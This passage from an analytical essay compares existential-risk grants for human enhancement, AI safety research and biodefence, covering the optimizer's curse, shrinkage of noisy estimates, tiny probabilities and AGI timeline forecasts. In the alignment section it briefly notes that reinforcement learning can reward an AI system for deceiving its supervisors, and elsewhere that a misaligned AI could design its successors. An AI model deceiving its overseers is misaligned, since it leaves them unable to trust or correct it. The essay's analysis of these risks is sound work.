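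Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. With three equal options, the highest estimate is too high by 0.85 standard deviations on average. Muehlhauser (2011), in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, quotes a figure of about two standard deviations for thirty options. A funder who looked at thirty grants like these would expect about 8 basis points from the one that looked best and get 4.

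The effect is weaker when some options really are better than others, but the difference is smaller than Smith and Winkler first reported. Their simulation contained a mistake, which they corrected in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007). When the true values of three options are one standard deviation apart, someone who trusts the estimates picks the best option 73% of the time, and the average disappointment across all choices is 0.54 standard deviations. The original paper reported 0.22.

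Comparing accurate estimates with noisy ones can also lead to bad choices. A comment on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives an example with ten boxes of gold coins. The first box is accurately labelled 50. The labels on the other nine can be wrong by up to 19 coins in either direction, and they read 53, 52, 37, 60, 44, 36, 56, 45 and 54. Five of these look better than the first box, but all nine hold 45 coins, so anyone who takes the box marked 60 gets five fewer coins than the first box holds.

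In *The best cause will disappoint you* (2026), the blogger titotal ran a similar contest between imaginary charities ten thousand times. The charities' true effects had a standard deviation of 100 lives saved per million dollars. The estimates for 15 "grounded" charities had errors with a standard deviation of 50 lives, and those for 15 "speculative" ones had errors four times as large. A speculative charity had the highest estimate 93% of the time, but it was usually the wrong choice. Ignoring the speculative charities saved nearly twice as many lives as picking the highest estimate overall.

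This result assumes that speculative charities are no better on average than charities with solid evidence behind them, and that their true effects vary no more. Supporters of long shots would reject this assumption because they think the best speculative work is far more valuable than anything with solid evidence. If they are right, ignoring that work would be a serious mistake.

### Shrinking a noisy estimate

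The standard correction combines an estimate with a prior, which is what one would have expected before making the estimate. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, illustrates this with beer ratings in *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). The review site BeerAdvocate scored every beer as if it had ten extra reviews at the site's average of 3.66 stars. A beer with three real five-star reviews therefore scored 3.97, and a beer with a hundred of them scored 4.88.

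If both the errors and the true values follow a normal distribution, the correction is:

adjusted estimate = α × estimate + (1 − α) × prior

α = 1 ÷ (1 + (error spread ÷ true spread)²)

The error spread is the standard deviation of the errors, and the true spread is the standard deviation of the real values among options of that kind. In titotal's model, α is 0.8 for grounded charities and 0.2 for speculative ones. With a prior of zero, a speculative charity needs an estimate four times as high as a grounded charity's to get the same adjusted estimate. After this correction, the highest adjusted estimate belonged to a grounded charity 90% of the time, and the choice between the two groups was right 75% of the time.

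The same formula applies to the three grants of $100 million. Suppose a typical grant of this size reduces risk by 2 basis points, so the prior is 2. The error spreads and true spreads below are also invented, and all figures are in basis points.

| | Human enhancement | AI safety research | Biodefence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original estimate | 5.5 | 4.9 | 3.6 |
| Error spread | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Adjusted, if the true spread is 2 | 2.7 | 2.9 | 3.3 |
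| Adjusted, if the true spread is 6 | 4.4 | 4.3 | 3.6 |

If grants differ only modestly in real value, the correction reverses the ranking and biodefence comes first. If they differ a great deal, a high estimate is more likely to reflect real value, and the original ranking holds. Nobody has measured how much grants to reduce existential risk truly differ in value, because nobody observes how much risk a past grant removed. Online companies, by contrast, can draw their priors from data on their own experiments, as Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026) do in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*.

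The prior is also hard to estimate. In a comment on Karnofsky's post, David Barry considers a health programme with an estimated cost of $100 per life saved and assumes it is among the best 5%. If the middle 95% of programmes differ in cost-effectiveness by a factor of 10, a typical one costs about $260 per life saved. If they differ by a factor of 10,000, a typical one costs about $4,500 per life saved.

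For reasons like these, Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019) argues that Bayesian corrections are often unrealistic and that precise probabilities cannot capture every kind of uncertainty. titotal accepts that a correction introduces new errors and could make matters worse. But relying on gut feeling doesn't avoid the curse, because feelings about grants are noisy too and people still pick the grant they feel best about.

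Karnofsky prefers an openly stated intuition to a formula that leaves out most of what a person knows. He also opposes arbitrary discounts, such as multiplying every speculative estimate by 10%, because the right discount depends on how weak the evidence is and how far the estimate lies from the prior. According to titotal, GiveWell now uses a more specific discount for deworming, multiplying the measured benefit by 0.13 because the evidence that deworming raises incomes comes almost entirely from follow-ups to a single experiment. Funders of existential risk work could likewise publish a discount for each weak piece of evidence and explain why they chose it, so that critics could dispute their reasons.

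### Errors in a chain of steps

A very small probability is usually the product of several larger ones, so errors in estimating them multiply too. One common error is to treat the steps as independent. Suppose a brain implant project needs a working device, approval from regulators and enough volunteers, and an analyst gives each a 30% chance. Multiplying them gives 2.7%. But a device that works well is more likely to win approval, and an approved device will attract volunteers. If approval has a 70% chance once the device works, and finding enough volunteers has an 80% chance once regulators approve it, the chance of success is 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.8, or about 17%.

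Leaving out routes to success also makes an estimate too low. Even if one method of human enhancement would probably fail, another might work. Anders Sandberg, in *My adventures in demonology* (2017), suggests reasoning backwards from an outcome to everything that could have caused it. He proposes this for finding overlooked dangers, but it works equally well for finding overlooked routes to success. If ten methods each had a 3% chance of working, and their failures were unrelated, the chance that at least one worked would be 26%. Real methods share obstacles, such as ignorance of what makes a brain good at solving problems, so the true figure would be between 3% and 26%.

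The opposite error is to round up. Many people are reluctant to call a step very unlikely when a colleague has devoted years to it. If five steps each have a 10% chance, the chance that all five succeed is one in 100,000. Rounding each step up to 20% makes it about one in 3,000, which is 32 times too high. The best protection against all three errors is to compare the final estimate with the success rate of similar projects, where there is a record of it.

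Bostrom warns that an analysis may itself be flawed, and this matters most when the estimated probability is very small. Sandberg and his colleagues ran into this problem when they examined the risk that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would destroy the Earth. Sandberg's remedy is to use several independent arguments. An estimate that a project has a one in ten million chance of success has the same problem, because the analyst may well have missed a way for the project to succeed or, equally, to do harm.

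### What made-up numbers can do

*Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (tsvibt, 2024), an essay on making people who are far better at solving hard problems, summarises the methods in a "table of made-up numbers". The author repeats several times in the caption that the numbers are made up, and one reader praised this labelling in the comments. Readers could at least use the invented figures to see where they disagreed. One thought that brain emulation, which means running a scanned brain as software, was closer than the table indicated, and pointed to a prediction market that gave it a 48% chance by 2039. A reply objected that such markets are weak evidence about anything more than a year away.

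Other numbers in the essay come with a calculation. For example, tsvibt estimates that selecting gene variants could raise IQ by about 50 points. Known variants explain at least a ninth of the variance in IQ, so each standard deviation of selection on them raises IQ by about a third of a standard deviation (the square root of a ninth). Selecting by 10 standard deviations would then raise IQ by about 3.3 standard deviations of 15 points each. A geneticist could dispute the inputs, or doubt that the effects still add up so far outside the normal range. A critic has much less to examine in a bare guess that a method has a 20% chance of success.

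Made-up numbers are useful for finding out which assumptions matter and for rejecting an option that looks poor even on generous assumptions, but they cannot decide between options that look about equally good. People who copy a guess also tend to leave out that it was a guess, as happened with the 2008 questionnaire on nanotechnology. Anyone who reuses one should say where it came from.

### Pascal's mugging and the case for ignoring tiny chances

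Bostrom's *Pascal's Mugging* (2009) is a short dialogue about acting on a tiny probability. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet. In return, he promises to use magic to give Pascal 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life. Pascal thinks there is a one in 10 quadrillion chance that the mugger will do it. To him the wallet is worth one happy day, while the offer is worth 100 happy days in expectation, so he hands the wallet over. If Pascal had named a lower probability, the mugger could have promised more.

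Karnofsky thinks Pascal's mistake is to take a wild estimate literally. Suppose the values of a person's actions have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and someone claims that a new action is worth X. If the claim is so rough that its error has a standard deviation of X, correcting for the error reduces the action's estimated value to X ÷ (X² + 1). A claim of 10 is then worth about 0.1, and a claim of 100 about 0.01, so larger claims count for less.

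Toby Ord replied in the comments that a normal prior is wrong for such cases. Under a normal distribution, enormous effects are practically impossible, so almost no evidence could establish one. Yet a few inventions and epidemics have mattered vastly more than most events. With a prior that allows for rare, enormous effects, the adjusted value can keep growing as the claimed effect grows, so shrinkage weakens the mugger's argument but doesn't defeat it.

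A simpler response is to treat very small probabilities as zero. Bradley Monton defends this in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019). He argues that a person lives only once, and that someone who keeps paying for tiny chances will almost certainly end up poorer and gain nothing in return. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon set the threshold at one in 10,000, which he took to be the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within a day. Monton sets his far lower, at about one in two quadrillion.

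Ignoring small chances causes serious problems. In *Probability Discounting and Money Pumps*, Petra Kosonen shows that people who ignore them can accept a series of trades that each look fine to them and end up certainly worse off. What gets ignored also depends on how finely someone divides the possibilities. A 1% chance of a terrible pandemic can be divided into a thousand more specific pandemics, each with a chance of one in 100,000. Someone using Buffon's line could ignore each of these, and so ignore the whole 1% chance.

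Hayden Wilkinson takes the other side in *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022). He defends fanaticism, the view that for any guaranteed benefit, some tiny chance of a large enough benefit is better. One of his arguments begins with the claim that most people would accept a very slightly smaller chance of a prize if the prize were vastly larger. Suppose we start with a guaranteed prize and repeat this trade, each time multiplying the chance by 0.99 and the prize by ten. After 2,000 trades the chance is about one in 540 million, although every trade looked like an improvement. To deny that the final gamble is better than the guaranteed prize, we must either refuse one of the trades or deny that a series of improvements leads to something better.

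Anyone who refuses to follow the steps all the way must pick one at which a one per cent cut in the chance outweighs any gain in the prize. To many people that seems less absurd than Pascal giving his wallet to the mugger. Still, Wilkinson's argument is strong enough that a blanket rule against small probabilities needs a better defence than the oddness of the mugger's offer.

### Wanting to make a difference oneself

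Some people avoid long shots because they would hate to have achieved nothing. *On the Desire to Make a Difference* (Greaves et al., 2024) distinguishes this concern from wanting the world to go well. It shows that people who are risk-averse about their own contribution can make choices that together produce a worse result by everyone's standards.

Suppose each of 10,000 donors can either save one life for certain or take a 1% chance of saving 200. The gamble saves two lives on average, but each donor who takes it has a 99% chance of saving nobody. If all the donors choose the certain option, they save 10,000 lives, whereas if they all gamble and their chances are independent, they save about 20,000 and almost certainly more than 14,000. A donor who cares about the lives saved, and expects the others to gamble too, has little reason to choose the certain option.

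A strong wish to make a difference oneself is little help in choosing between ways of reducing existential risk. In the worked example, the biodefence grant has a 12% chance of lowering the risk by 0.3 percentage points, so the chance that it prevents an existential catastrophe is about one in 2,800. For the enhancement grant, the chance is about one in 1,300, before subtracting the harm it might do. Someone who cannot accept such low odds should probably work on something else, or choose biodefence for its benefits in ordinary epidemics.

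### Which chances are small enough to ignore

The table shows these chances on the same scale as the thresholds that philosophers have proposed. It also includes the reduction in existential risk that Bostrom uses in his argument about future lives, which is a millionth of a percentage point.

| Chance | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,300 | The $100 million enhancement grant prevents a catastrophe |
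| 1 in 2,800 | The $100 million biodefence grant prevents a catastrophe |
| 1 in 10,000 | Buffon's line |
| 1 in 130,000 | A hundredth share of the enhancement grant |
| 1 in 100 million | Bostrom's reduction of a millionth of a percentage point |
| 1 in 2 quadrillion | Monton's line |
| 1 in 10 quadrillion | The mugger keeps his promise |

A 1% chance is well above all of these lines, and a 0.01% chance is exactly on Buffon's, the strictest. People routinely take precautions against smaller chances. Fastening a seat belt is not fanatical, even though the chance that a short car journey will end in a fatal crash is far below one in a million. The dispute matters much more for arguments that combine a chance of one in a billion or less with trillions of future lives. Even there it may not be decisive, because Kosonen argues in *Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future* that the case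 for giving priority to the far future survives even if we treat very small probabilities as zero.

A fixed threshold is awkward because whether a project is funded can depend on how many donors split the cost. If one funder spends $100 million on enhancement, it has a one in 1,300 chance of preventing a catastrophe, which is above Buffon's threshold. If a hundred funders give $1 million each, each has a chance of about one in 130,000, which is below it. They would all treat their chance as zero and keep their money, even though together they would have had the same effect as the single funder. It makes more sense to estimate the whole project's chance of success and then how much each contribution adds to it.

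But some options remain very unlikely to succeed however many donors support them, because an option's chance of success can't exceed the chance that its basic premise is right. If the mugger told a million people the same story, it would still have only a one in 10 quadrillion chance of being true. Similarly, if a proposed machine is physically impossible, researchers couldn't build it even with a thousand grants.

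### Checks before funding a long shot

Replacing single numbers with ranges shows where the expected benefit comes from. In the worked example, the money has a 5% chance of making enhancement succeed. Suppose this is an average of three equally likely possibilities: 0.5%, 2% and 12.5%. The grant would then change existential risk as follows:

- At 0.5%, it would increase risk by 1.25 basis points.
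- At 2%, it would reduce risk by 1 basis point.
- At 12.5%, it would reduce risk by 16.75 basis points.

The average is still a reduction of 5.5 basis points, but all of it comes from the optimistic case. In the other two cases, AI safety research would be the better choice, at 4.9 basis points. A funder who used the middle value of 2% instead of the average would reject enhancement, so the decision can depend on which of the two an analyst reports.

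The next check is to find how far each factor must move before the ranking changes. Enhancement loses its lead over AI safety research if any one of its four multiplied factors falls by just over 8%. For example, a drop in its chance of being ready in time from 30% to 27% would be enough. Nobody can estimate such things that precisely, so the two are effectively tied. Biodefence comes first if the reduction in risk from success is just over a quarter smaller than assumed for both of the others. Both reductions could easily be that much smaller at once, because both depend on how dangerous AI is.

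A study is worth paying for if its result could change the decision. Suppose the harm from enhancement is equally likely to be 0.5 or 3.5 basis points, which averages to the 2 in the worked example. Enhancement would then reduce risk by 7 basis points if the harm is low or 4 if it is high. A study that showed which figure is right would let the funder switch to AI safety research if the harm is high, raising the expected reduction from 5.5 to 5.95 basis points. At about $18 million per basis point, that information is worth about $8 million. But a study of whether the biodefence grant's chance of success is 25% or 35% would be worth nothing for this decision, because even at 35% biodefence would reduce risk by only 4.2 basis points and would still come last.

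A comment on *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It* advises examining the option that looks best more closely than the rest, since its estimate is the most likely to be too high. But more research isn't always worth the money. Sandberg modelled how to divide a fixed budget between estimating the probabilities of a hundred scenarios and preparing for them. Unless the estimates were cheap to improve, it was better to skip the research and spread the preparation evenly across the scenarios.

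## Whether a slow technology would be ready in time

In the worked example, enhancement has a 30% chance of being ready in time, compared with 90% for AI safety research and 80% for biodefence. For an option aimed at the risk from AI, the deadline is roughly the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive work. Nobody knows when AGI will arrive or when an unfinished technology will be ready, so t depends on a probability distribution for each date.

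Comparing only the most likely dates can make a technology look useless even when it has a substantial chance of being ready before AGI. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a technology is equally likely to be ready in 2035 or 2045, while AGI has a 50% chance of arriving in 2030, 25% in 2040 and 25% in 2060. AGI's most likely date is before either date for the technology. But the technology would come first half the time if it were ready in 2035 and a quarter of the time if it were ready in 2045, so t is 37.5%.

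### When forecasters expect AGI

Recent forecasts differ by more than twenty years, partly because they predict different events. The earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, whose *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slows AI down much. On Metaculus, a public forecasting website, some 1,900 people have forecast when the "first general AI system" will arrive. A copy of that question on another site, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, gives part of the definition, including a two-hour Turing test in which judges ask difficult questions and try to tell the system from a human. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel gives the latest dates.

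| Forecast | What has to exist | When |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI researchers so good that a company would rather rely on them alone than have the world's best human researchers without AI | Probably 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI that is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks and can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
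| Metaculus, October 2026 | One system that passes the two-hour test and several others, including robotic tasks | November 2030 (range March 2028 to October 2036) |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, April–May 2026 | AI on sale that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour | 2050 (25% by 2039, 75% by 2065) |
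| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters, April–May 2026 | The same | 2047 |

The panel's dates are conditional on most of its members agreeing before 2100 that AGI exists, which the median expert thinks is 80% likely. Multiplying the probability for each date by 80% gives a roughly 20% chance of AGI by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065.

The panel answered before the evidence that most changed other forecasts was published. On 5 November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, reported that AI progress at Anthropic was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company, but Anthropic redacted the most important evidence as proprietary. Outsiders therefore can't check the finding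 that did most to bring the AI Futures Project's dates forward.

Other evidence also suggests that the panel's dates are too late. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters had underestimated it the most, but that AI experts had underestimated it too. The panel's median expert, for example, predicted that by the end of 2026 the best AI would have an 80% chance of completing software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. METR had already measured 3.1 hours in early May, before the survey closed.

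But benchmarks may exaggerate what AI can do at work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that AI handles much shorter tasks in real research than on benchmarks. The length of real tasks that AI completes 80% of the time at OpenAI grew far more slowly from June to October than the AI Futures Project's original scenario implied. *Quickly, There's No Time*, a commentary that broadly welcomes the shorter forecasts, still puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at slightly under 50%.

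These forecasts also change quickly. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their expected dates had become only slightly earlier. Three months later, Lifland's median for the superhuman researcher had moved from about 2030 to 2027. Between June and October, the Metaculus date for a weaker form of general AI moved from June 2028 to September 2027. A thirty-year programme cannot change direction every quarter, and whether AGI arrives in 2027 or 2030 makes little difference to it. The chance that AGI takes until the 2040s or later is what matters, and the headline dates don't show it.

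The deadline could also come before AGI. Lifland and colleagues think companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher. If companies used a misaligned one to design its successors, the outcome might be settled before AI could do every other job.

### How long the options take

Reprogenetics, technology that lets parents make genomic choices for their future children, is the clearest case of a slow option. TsviBT argued in the Effective Altruism Forum post *New cause area* (2026) that it deserves far more money as a way to reduce existential risk. A commenter, Riccardo Zucco, replied that the biggest obstacle is time, because an enhanced child born today would not be an active researcher for at least 20 to 25 years. TsviBT estimated 15 to 20 years, noting that the mathematician John von Neumann began making significant contributions at about 20. Von Neumann started unusually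 early even for a gifted person, but a programme like this might need only a few such people.

The technology also has to be developed first. Elsewhere TsviBT has guessed that this would take 5 to 10 years, given $200 million to $1 billion. The $100 million in the worked example would cover at most half of that. If development began now, and conception and pregnancy took another year, the first enhanced researchers would start work in 21 to 36 years, between about 2047 and 2062. On the expert panel's forecast, AGI would probably not have arrived by 2047 but probably would have by 2062. The Metaculus range ends more than a decade before 2047.

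TsviBT accepted that enhanced children would largely come too late if AGI arrived within 15 years. But he thought the prospect of enhancement could help sooner, by showing that humanity can solve its hardest problems without risking everything on AGI. Zucco doubted that society would give up AGI if it could have it before enhancement. This doubt seems reasonable, since the companies building AGI expect to profit from it.

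Methods that work on adults would avoid the wait for children to grow up, which takes more than half of the total time for reprogenetics. TsviBT considers these methods speculative, hard to speed up and in some cases dangerous. Researchers can study how gene variants affect people who already carry them, but a new kind of brain drug or implant has no existing users to study. An adult method might therefore be ready much sooner than reprogenetics or never work at all, so averaging the two possibilities would be misleading.

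Biodefence has a different deadline, the next extreme pandemic. Much of the technology it needs, such as air filters and genetic sequencing, already exists, and vaccines now take far less time to develop. AI safety research can affect systems that companies are training now, but a three-year project would finish too late if the decisive systems arrived in 2027. A funder who accepted the earliest forecasts would therefore have to reduce t for AI safety research as well.

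### What it is worth to finish sooner

A technology that takes decades may still be worth speeding up. TsviBT argues in *The benefit of intervening sooner* (2022) that finishing a technology earlier helps in exactly those futures where AGI arrives between the new completion date and the old one. If f is the yearly chance of AGI around that time and n is the number of years gained, the benefit is about f × n. With a 1% chance of AGI in each of the next hundred years, finishing five years earlier means the technology is ready in time in an additional 5% of possible futures.

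The full calculation accounts for uncertainty about how long the technology will take. For each possible duration of d years, it multiplies the chance that the work takes that long by the chance that AGI arrives between d + s₁ and d + s₂ years from now, where s₁ and s₂ are the earlier and later starting dates. The sum of these products is the benefit of starting at s₁ rather than s₂.

TsviBT applies this to a plan in which people with amplified intelligence solve alignment. For the first 20 years after the method exists they have no chance of success. They then have to complete ten stages of research, one after another, each taking two years on average, so the whole plan takes 40 years on average. If AGI has a 5% chance of arriving in any year when it has not yet arrived, the results are:

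| The method is ready in | Fall in the chance that AGI comes first |
|---|---|
| 5 years instead of 10 | 2.3 percentage points |
| 5 years instead of 15 | 4.2 percentage points |
| 10 years instead of 15 | 1.8 percentage points |
| 10 years instead of 20 | 3.2 percentage points |

If the yearly chance of AGI is 3%, moving the method from 15 years away to 10 is worth 3.1 points instead of 1.8. A lower yearly chance makes AGI less likely to arrive between years 10 and 15 if it has not arrived already, but much more likely not to have arrived by year 10.

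The benefit shrinks quickly when AGI is likely to come soon. If the yearly chance is 10%, having the method in 5 years instead of 10 adds only 0.4 points. At 16%, which puts the median date about four years away, close to the Metaculus forecast, it adds about 0.04 points. But someone who gave equal weight to 3% and 16% would get an average of about 1.8 points, nearly all of it from the 3% case. TsviBT's argument therefore holds even for someone who thinks AGI will probably come soon, as long as they aren't nearly certain of it. He thinks it is unreasonable to be more than 80% confident that AGI will arrive within 15 years.

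These numbers are much too high as estimates of the reduction in existential risk, because the model assumes that unaligned AGI is certain to destroy the world and that the amplified people eventually solve alignment. If AGI had a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe and they had a 50% chance of finding a solution, the 2.3 percentage points would fall to about 0.12. That would still be a large benefit, but it would require bringing the entire technology forward by five years, and nobody has shown what that would cost. TsviBT himself now calls some of the background assumptions "rather questionable".

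### A small change in timing, and a new ranking

The worked example is very sensitive to these forecasts. If AGI has a 3% chance of arriving in each year, a technology that takes 40 years has a 30% chance of coming first (0.97⁴⁰ ≈ 0.30), which is the figure used for enhancement. If the yearly chance is 4%, t falls to 20% (0.96⁴⁰ ≈ 0.20). The expected reduction in risk is then:

0.05 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 10 percentage points − 2 basis points = 3.0 basis points

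Enhancement drops from 5.5 basis points to 3.0 and from first place to last, behind AI safety research at 4.9 and biodefence at 3.6. The same change in forecast lowers a three-year AI safety project's chance of finishing in time only from 91% to 88%.

If enhancement's t fell below 8%, the grant would be expected to increase existential risk. This assumes that the harm stays the same however late the technology is. If the technology came late, some of the harm would disappear, because enhanced people cannot speed up AI research if AGI arrives before they grow up. But a project could cause other harm years before it produced a single researcher, by making AI developers afraid. *HIA and X-risk part 2*, an essay on how human intelligence amplification might increase the danger from AGI, suggests that developers might hurry for fear that enhanced people would replace them or stop their research.

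### If governments slowed AI down

Delaying AGI by ten years improves a slow technology's chances of being ready in time about as much as finishing the technology ten years sooner. With a 4% yearly chance of AGI, either change would raise t for the 40-year technology from 20% to 29%. A thirty-year pause would raise it to 66%. Enhancement would then reduce risk by about 14.6 basis points, far more than either of the other grants in the original example.

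A funder has to multiply that by the chance of such a pause. If it were 10%, t would average about 25% and enhancement would reduce risk by about 4 basis points. That is slightly better than biodefence but worse than AI safety research, which would also benefit from the extra time. The case for supporting enhancement because a pause is possible therefore depends partly on whether diplomacy can bring one about.

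TsviBT regards a slowdown as the top priority and enhancement as a way to end it, since a pause alone leaves the alignment problem unsolved. The likelihood of a pause depends partly on how gradually AI improves. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* reports Ord's view that the United States and China could eventually agree not to build superintelligence, because leaders would see the danger in existing systems rather than having to extrapolate. That requires enough time between the first alarming systems and the decisive ones. If the AI Futures Project is right about 2027, there may be very little time between them, so an agreement is most plausible in the futures where slow technologies already had the best chance of being ready.

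*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) argues that postponing superintelligence tends to lower total existential risk if the risk from AI is high compared with all other risks. Otherwise, delay tends to raise the total, because a safe superintelligence might have removed the other risks. Ord's estimates imply about a 7% risk over a century from everything except AI, or roughly 2 percentage points over thirty years. On his figures, a thirty-year delay would therefore have to reduce his 10% risk from AI by up to 2 points to avoid raising total risk. The paper also warns of a hardware overhang, in which computing power accumulates during the delay and lets AI advance suddenly afterwards.

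### Whether to plan for the shortest timelines

Some people would ignore slow options even if AGI might be decades away, because they think work matters most in the futures where AGI comes soon. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) gives two common reasons for this view: those futures are more neglected, and an AI takeover is more likely in them. An extra year of research also adds more to a total of three years than to a total of thirty.

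Forethought separates the probability of each timeline from its "leverage", meaning how much a given strategy would achieve if that timeline turned out to be correct. It considers the usual case for focusing on short timelines incomplete, because even if risk is high in them, there may be too little time to hire people, pass laws or finish experiments. Suppose there is a 40% chance that timelines are short. A quick project would reduce risk by 6 basis points, but only in that case, and a slow project would reduce it by 5 basis points, but only in the other 60% of cases. The expected reduction is 2.4 basis points for the quick project and 3.0 for the slow one, even though the quick one has more leverage.

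*Quickly, There's No Time* considers a plan bad if it needs more time than a 2027 deadline allows, and equally bad if it fails when events take longer. Few projects pass both tests alone, but a funder can pass them by supporting several. *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* (TsviBT, 2023) similarly recommends work that would help if AGI comes in 20 or 50 years, alongside work for the next ten.

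A funder who thinks reprogenetics is worthwhile only if AGI is far off still has to decide about it now, without knowing whether AGI is close. If the funder waits to find out, more money later can't make up for the delay, because a child born in 2036 will not be a researcher much before 2051.

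## What changes if alignment would be solved anyway

A technology that is ready before AGI can still make no difference. Suppose a group of enhanced researchers is funded to solve alignment and starts work in 2048, two years before AGI arrives, but ordinary researchers already solved it in 2045. The worked example accounts for this with factor c, the chance that the outcome still depends on the option, which is 50% for all three grants.

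### Three cases

For an option meant to help with alignment, that 50% comes from dividing the future into three cases. The chances are illustrative and assume that the option succeeds in time.

| Case | Chance | What the option adds |
|---|---|---|
| Others solve alignment without it | 40% | Nothing |
| Alignment succeeds only because of it | 50% | The whole fall in risk (e) |
| Alignment fails regardless | 10% | Nothing |

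The option earns all its value in the second case, so its average effect is 0.5 × e.

Ord's 10% risk for AI is an average over all three cases, so it should not limit e, as with the pandemic drug. If AI is safe whenever someone solves alignment, all the risk falls in the other two cases. Their combined probability is 60%, so the risk in them is about 17% (0.10 ÷ 0.6). The enhancement grant's e of 10 percentage points would remove about three-fifths of that.

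Different options can also have different values of c. Enhancement will be in time only if AGI is decades away. Ordinary researchers would then have decades to work on alignment, so they are more likely to solve it than if AGI arrives in 2030. If they have tried for 25 years and failed, the problem is probably very hard, and enhanced researchers might fail too. Both possibilities suggest a lower c for enhancement than for a three-year AI safety project, although the worked example uses the same c for both.

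### How likely others are to succeed

In 2020, the alignment researcher John Wentworth estimated about a 10% chance of "alignment by default", in which developers end up with aligned AI simply by continuing as they were (cited in *Charting the precipice*, Bernard's 2023 report for Rethink Priorities).

Holden Karnofsky argues for a similar possibility, which he calls "success without dignity". He thinks humanity has more than a 10% chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if the fields working on the problem stop growing and have no surprising insights. He suggests that the first AI systems at roughly human level might be easy to align, because they learn human concepts from human writing. One of those concepts is doing what a supervisor hopes for, and a little more training might be enough to make a system act on it. Companies could add fairly simple checks, such as training other AI systems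 to look for signs of danger. If this worked, aligned systems would outnumber misaligned ones, and people could use the aligned ones to do alignment research, enforce safety standards and repair security holes.

Karnofsky accepts that every stage could fail, and one of his reasons for hope has weakened. When he wrote, the most capable models learned mostly by predicting text, with very little reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning rewards a system for results, so it can reward the system for deceiving its supervisors. Karnofsky guessed that the situation would get worse, and developers now rely on reinforcement learning much more.

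Wentworth's and Karnofsky's figures are for a world with little extra effort. The first case also includes success by researchers whom other funders already support, so it should be more likely than alignment by default. Ord's 10% risk from AI leaves a 90% chance that AI causes no existential catastrophe, but some of that 90% may depend on the option a funder is considering. The AI Futures Project is more pessimistic and thinks companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher. A reasonable person could therefore put the chance of the first case anywhere from perhaps 15% to 80%.

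Karnofsky thinks extra effort on alignment matters most when the outcome is in real doubt. Ordinary alignment work is therefore less valuable if success is already very likely or very unlikely, though he does not conclude that it is pointless. For example, a project that doubles the odds of success would raise a 50% chance to 67%, but a 90% chance only to 95% and a 1% chance only to 2%.

### What aligned AI could do for us

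The first case also affects options unrelated to alignment, because very capable AI could take over the work they involve. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in a January 2026 essay that AI would be better than humans at essentially everything within a few years if progress continued at its current rate. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that he did not consider this certain. He asks readers to imagine a country of 50 million such systems, each more capable than any Nobel Prize winner. They also take ten actions for every one of ours, according to the passage quoted in Gizmodo's *Anthropic CEO worries humanity may not be mature enough for advanced AI*.

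If systems like these were aligned, they could develop vaccines, sensors and safe methods of human enhancement far faster than people can. Ten years of human research might save them a few weeks. Work done now would then matter mainly for the period before they arrived, and a funder who expected them soon would have little reason to pay for anything except making sure they were aligned.

This argument is much stronger for some projects than for others. A list of promising drug molecules loses its value once AI can produce a better one overnight. But an air filter installed in a school keeps cleaning the air, and even a very capable AI would need factories and electricians to make and install a million more. Enhancement is a mixed case. AI might design a safe method of reprogenetics within weeks, but the children would still take 15 to 20 years to grow up, so a head start would be hard to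 replace. However, they would no longer be needed to help solve alignment.

### Dangers that alignment leaves in place

The redundancy argument depends on aligned AI arriving before the next disaster and on people using it well. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* disputes both, arguing that some challenges will come before aligned superintelligence and that some solutions are possible only if people start on them early.

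Engineered pandemics are the clearest example of a danger that could come before aligned superintelligence. AI may help an attacker make a pathogen years before it can run a country's defences. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Amodei believes models are probably approaching the point where, without safeguards, they could guide someone with a scientific or technical degree but no training in biology through the whole process of making a bioweapon. If he is right, the years just before aligned superintelligence could be unusually dangerous, and a defence that worked only in those years would still be worth having.

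Alignment does not prevent misuse either. An AI system that faithfully does what its user wants will help a terrorist unless its developers have made it refuse. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that the fundamental danger is the power superintelligence would confer, rather than the chance that it goes rogue. He adds that much alignment work, though well meant, speeds progress towards catastrophic capabilities. In the worked example, this would mean a larger h for AI safety research, and an h of 5.4 basis points instead of 0.5 would cancel its whole benefit. Nielsen's criticism is most convincing for techniques that make AI products more useful, and much less convincing for tests that reveal when a system is dangerous.

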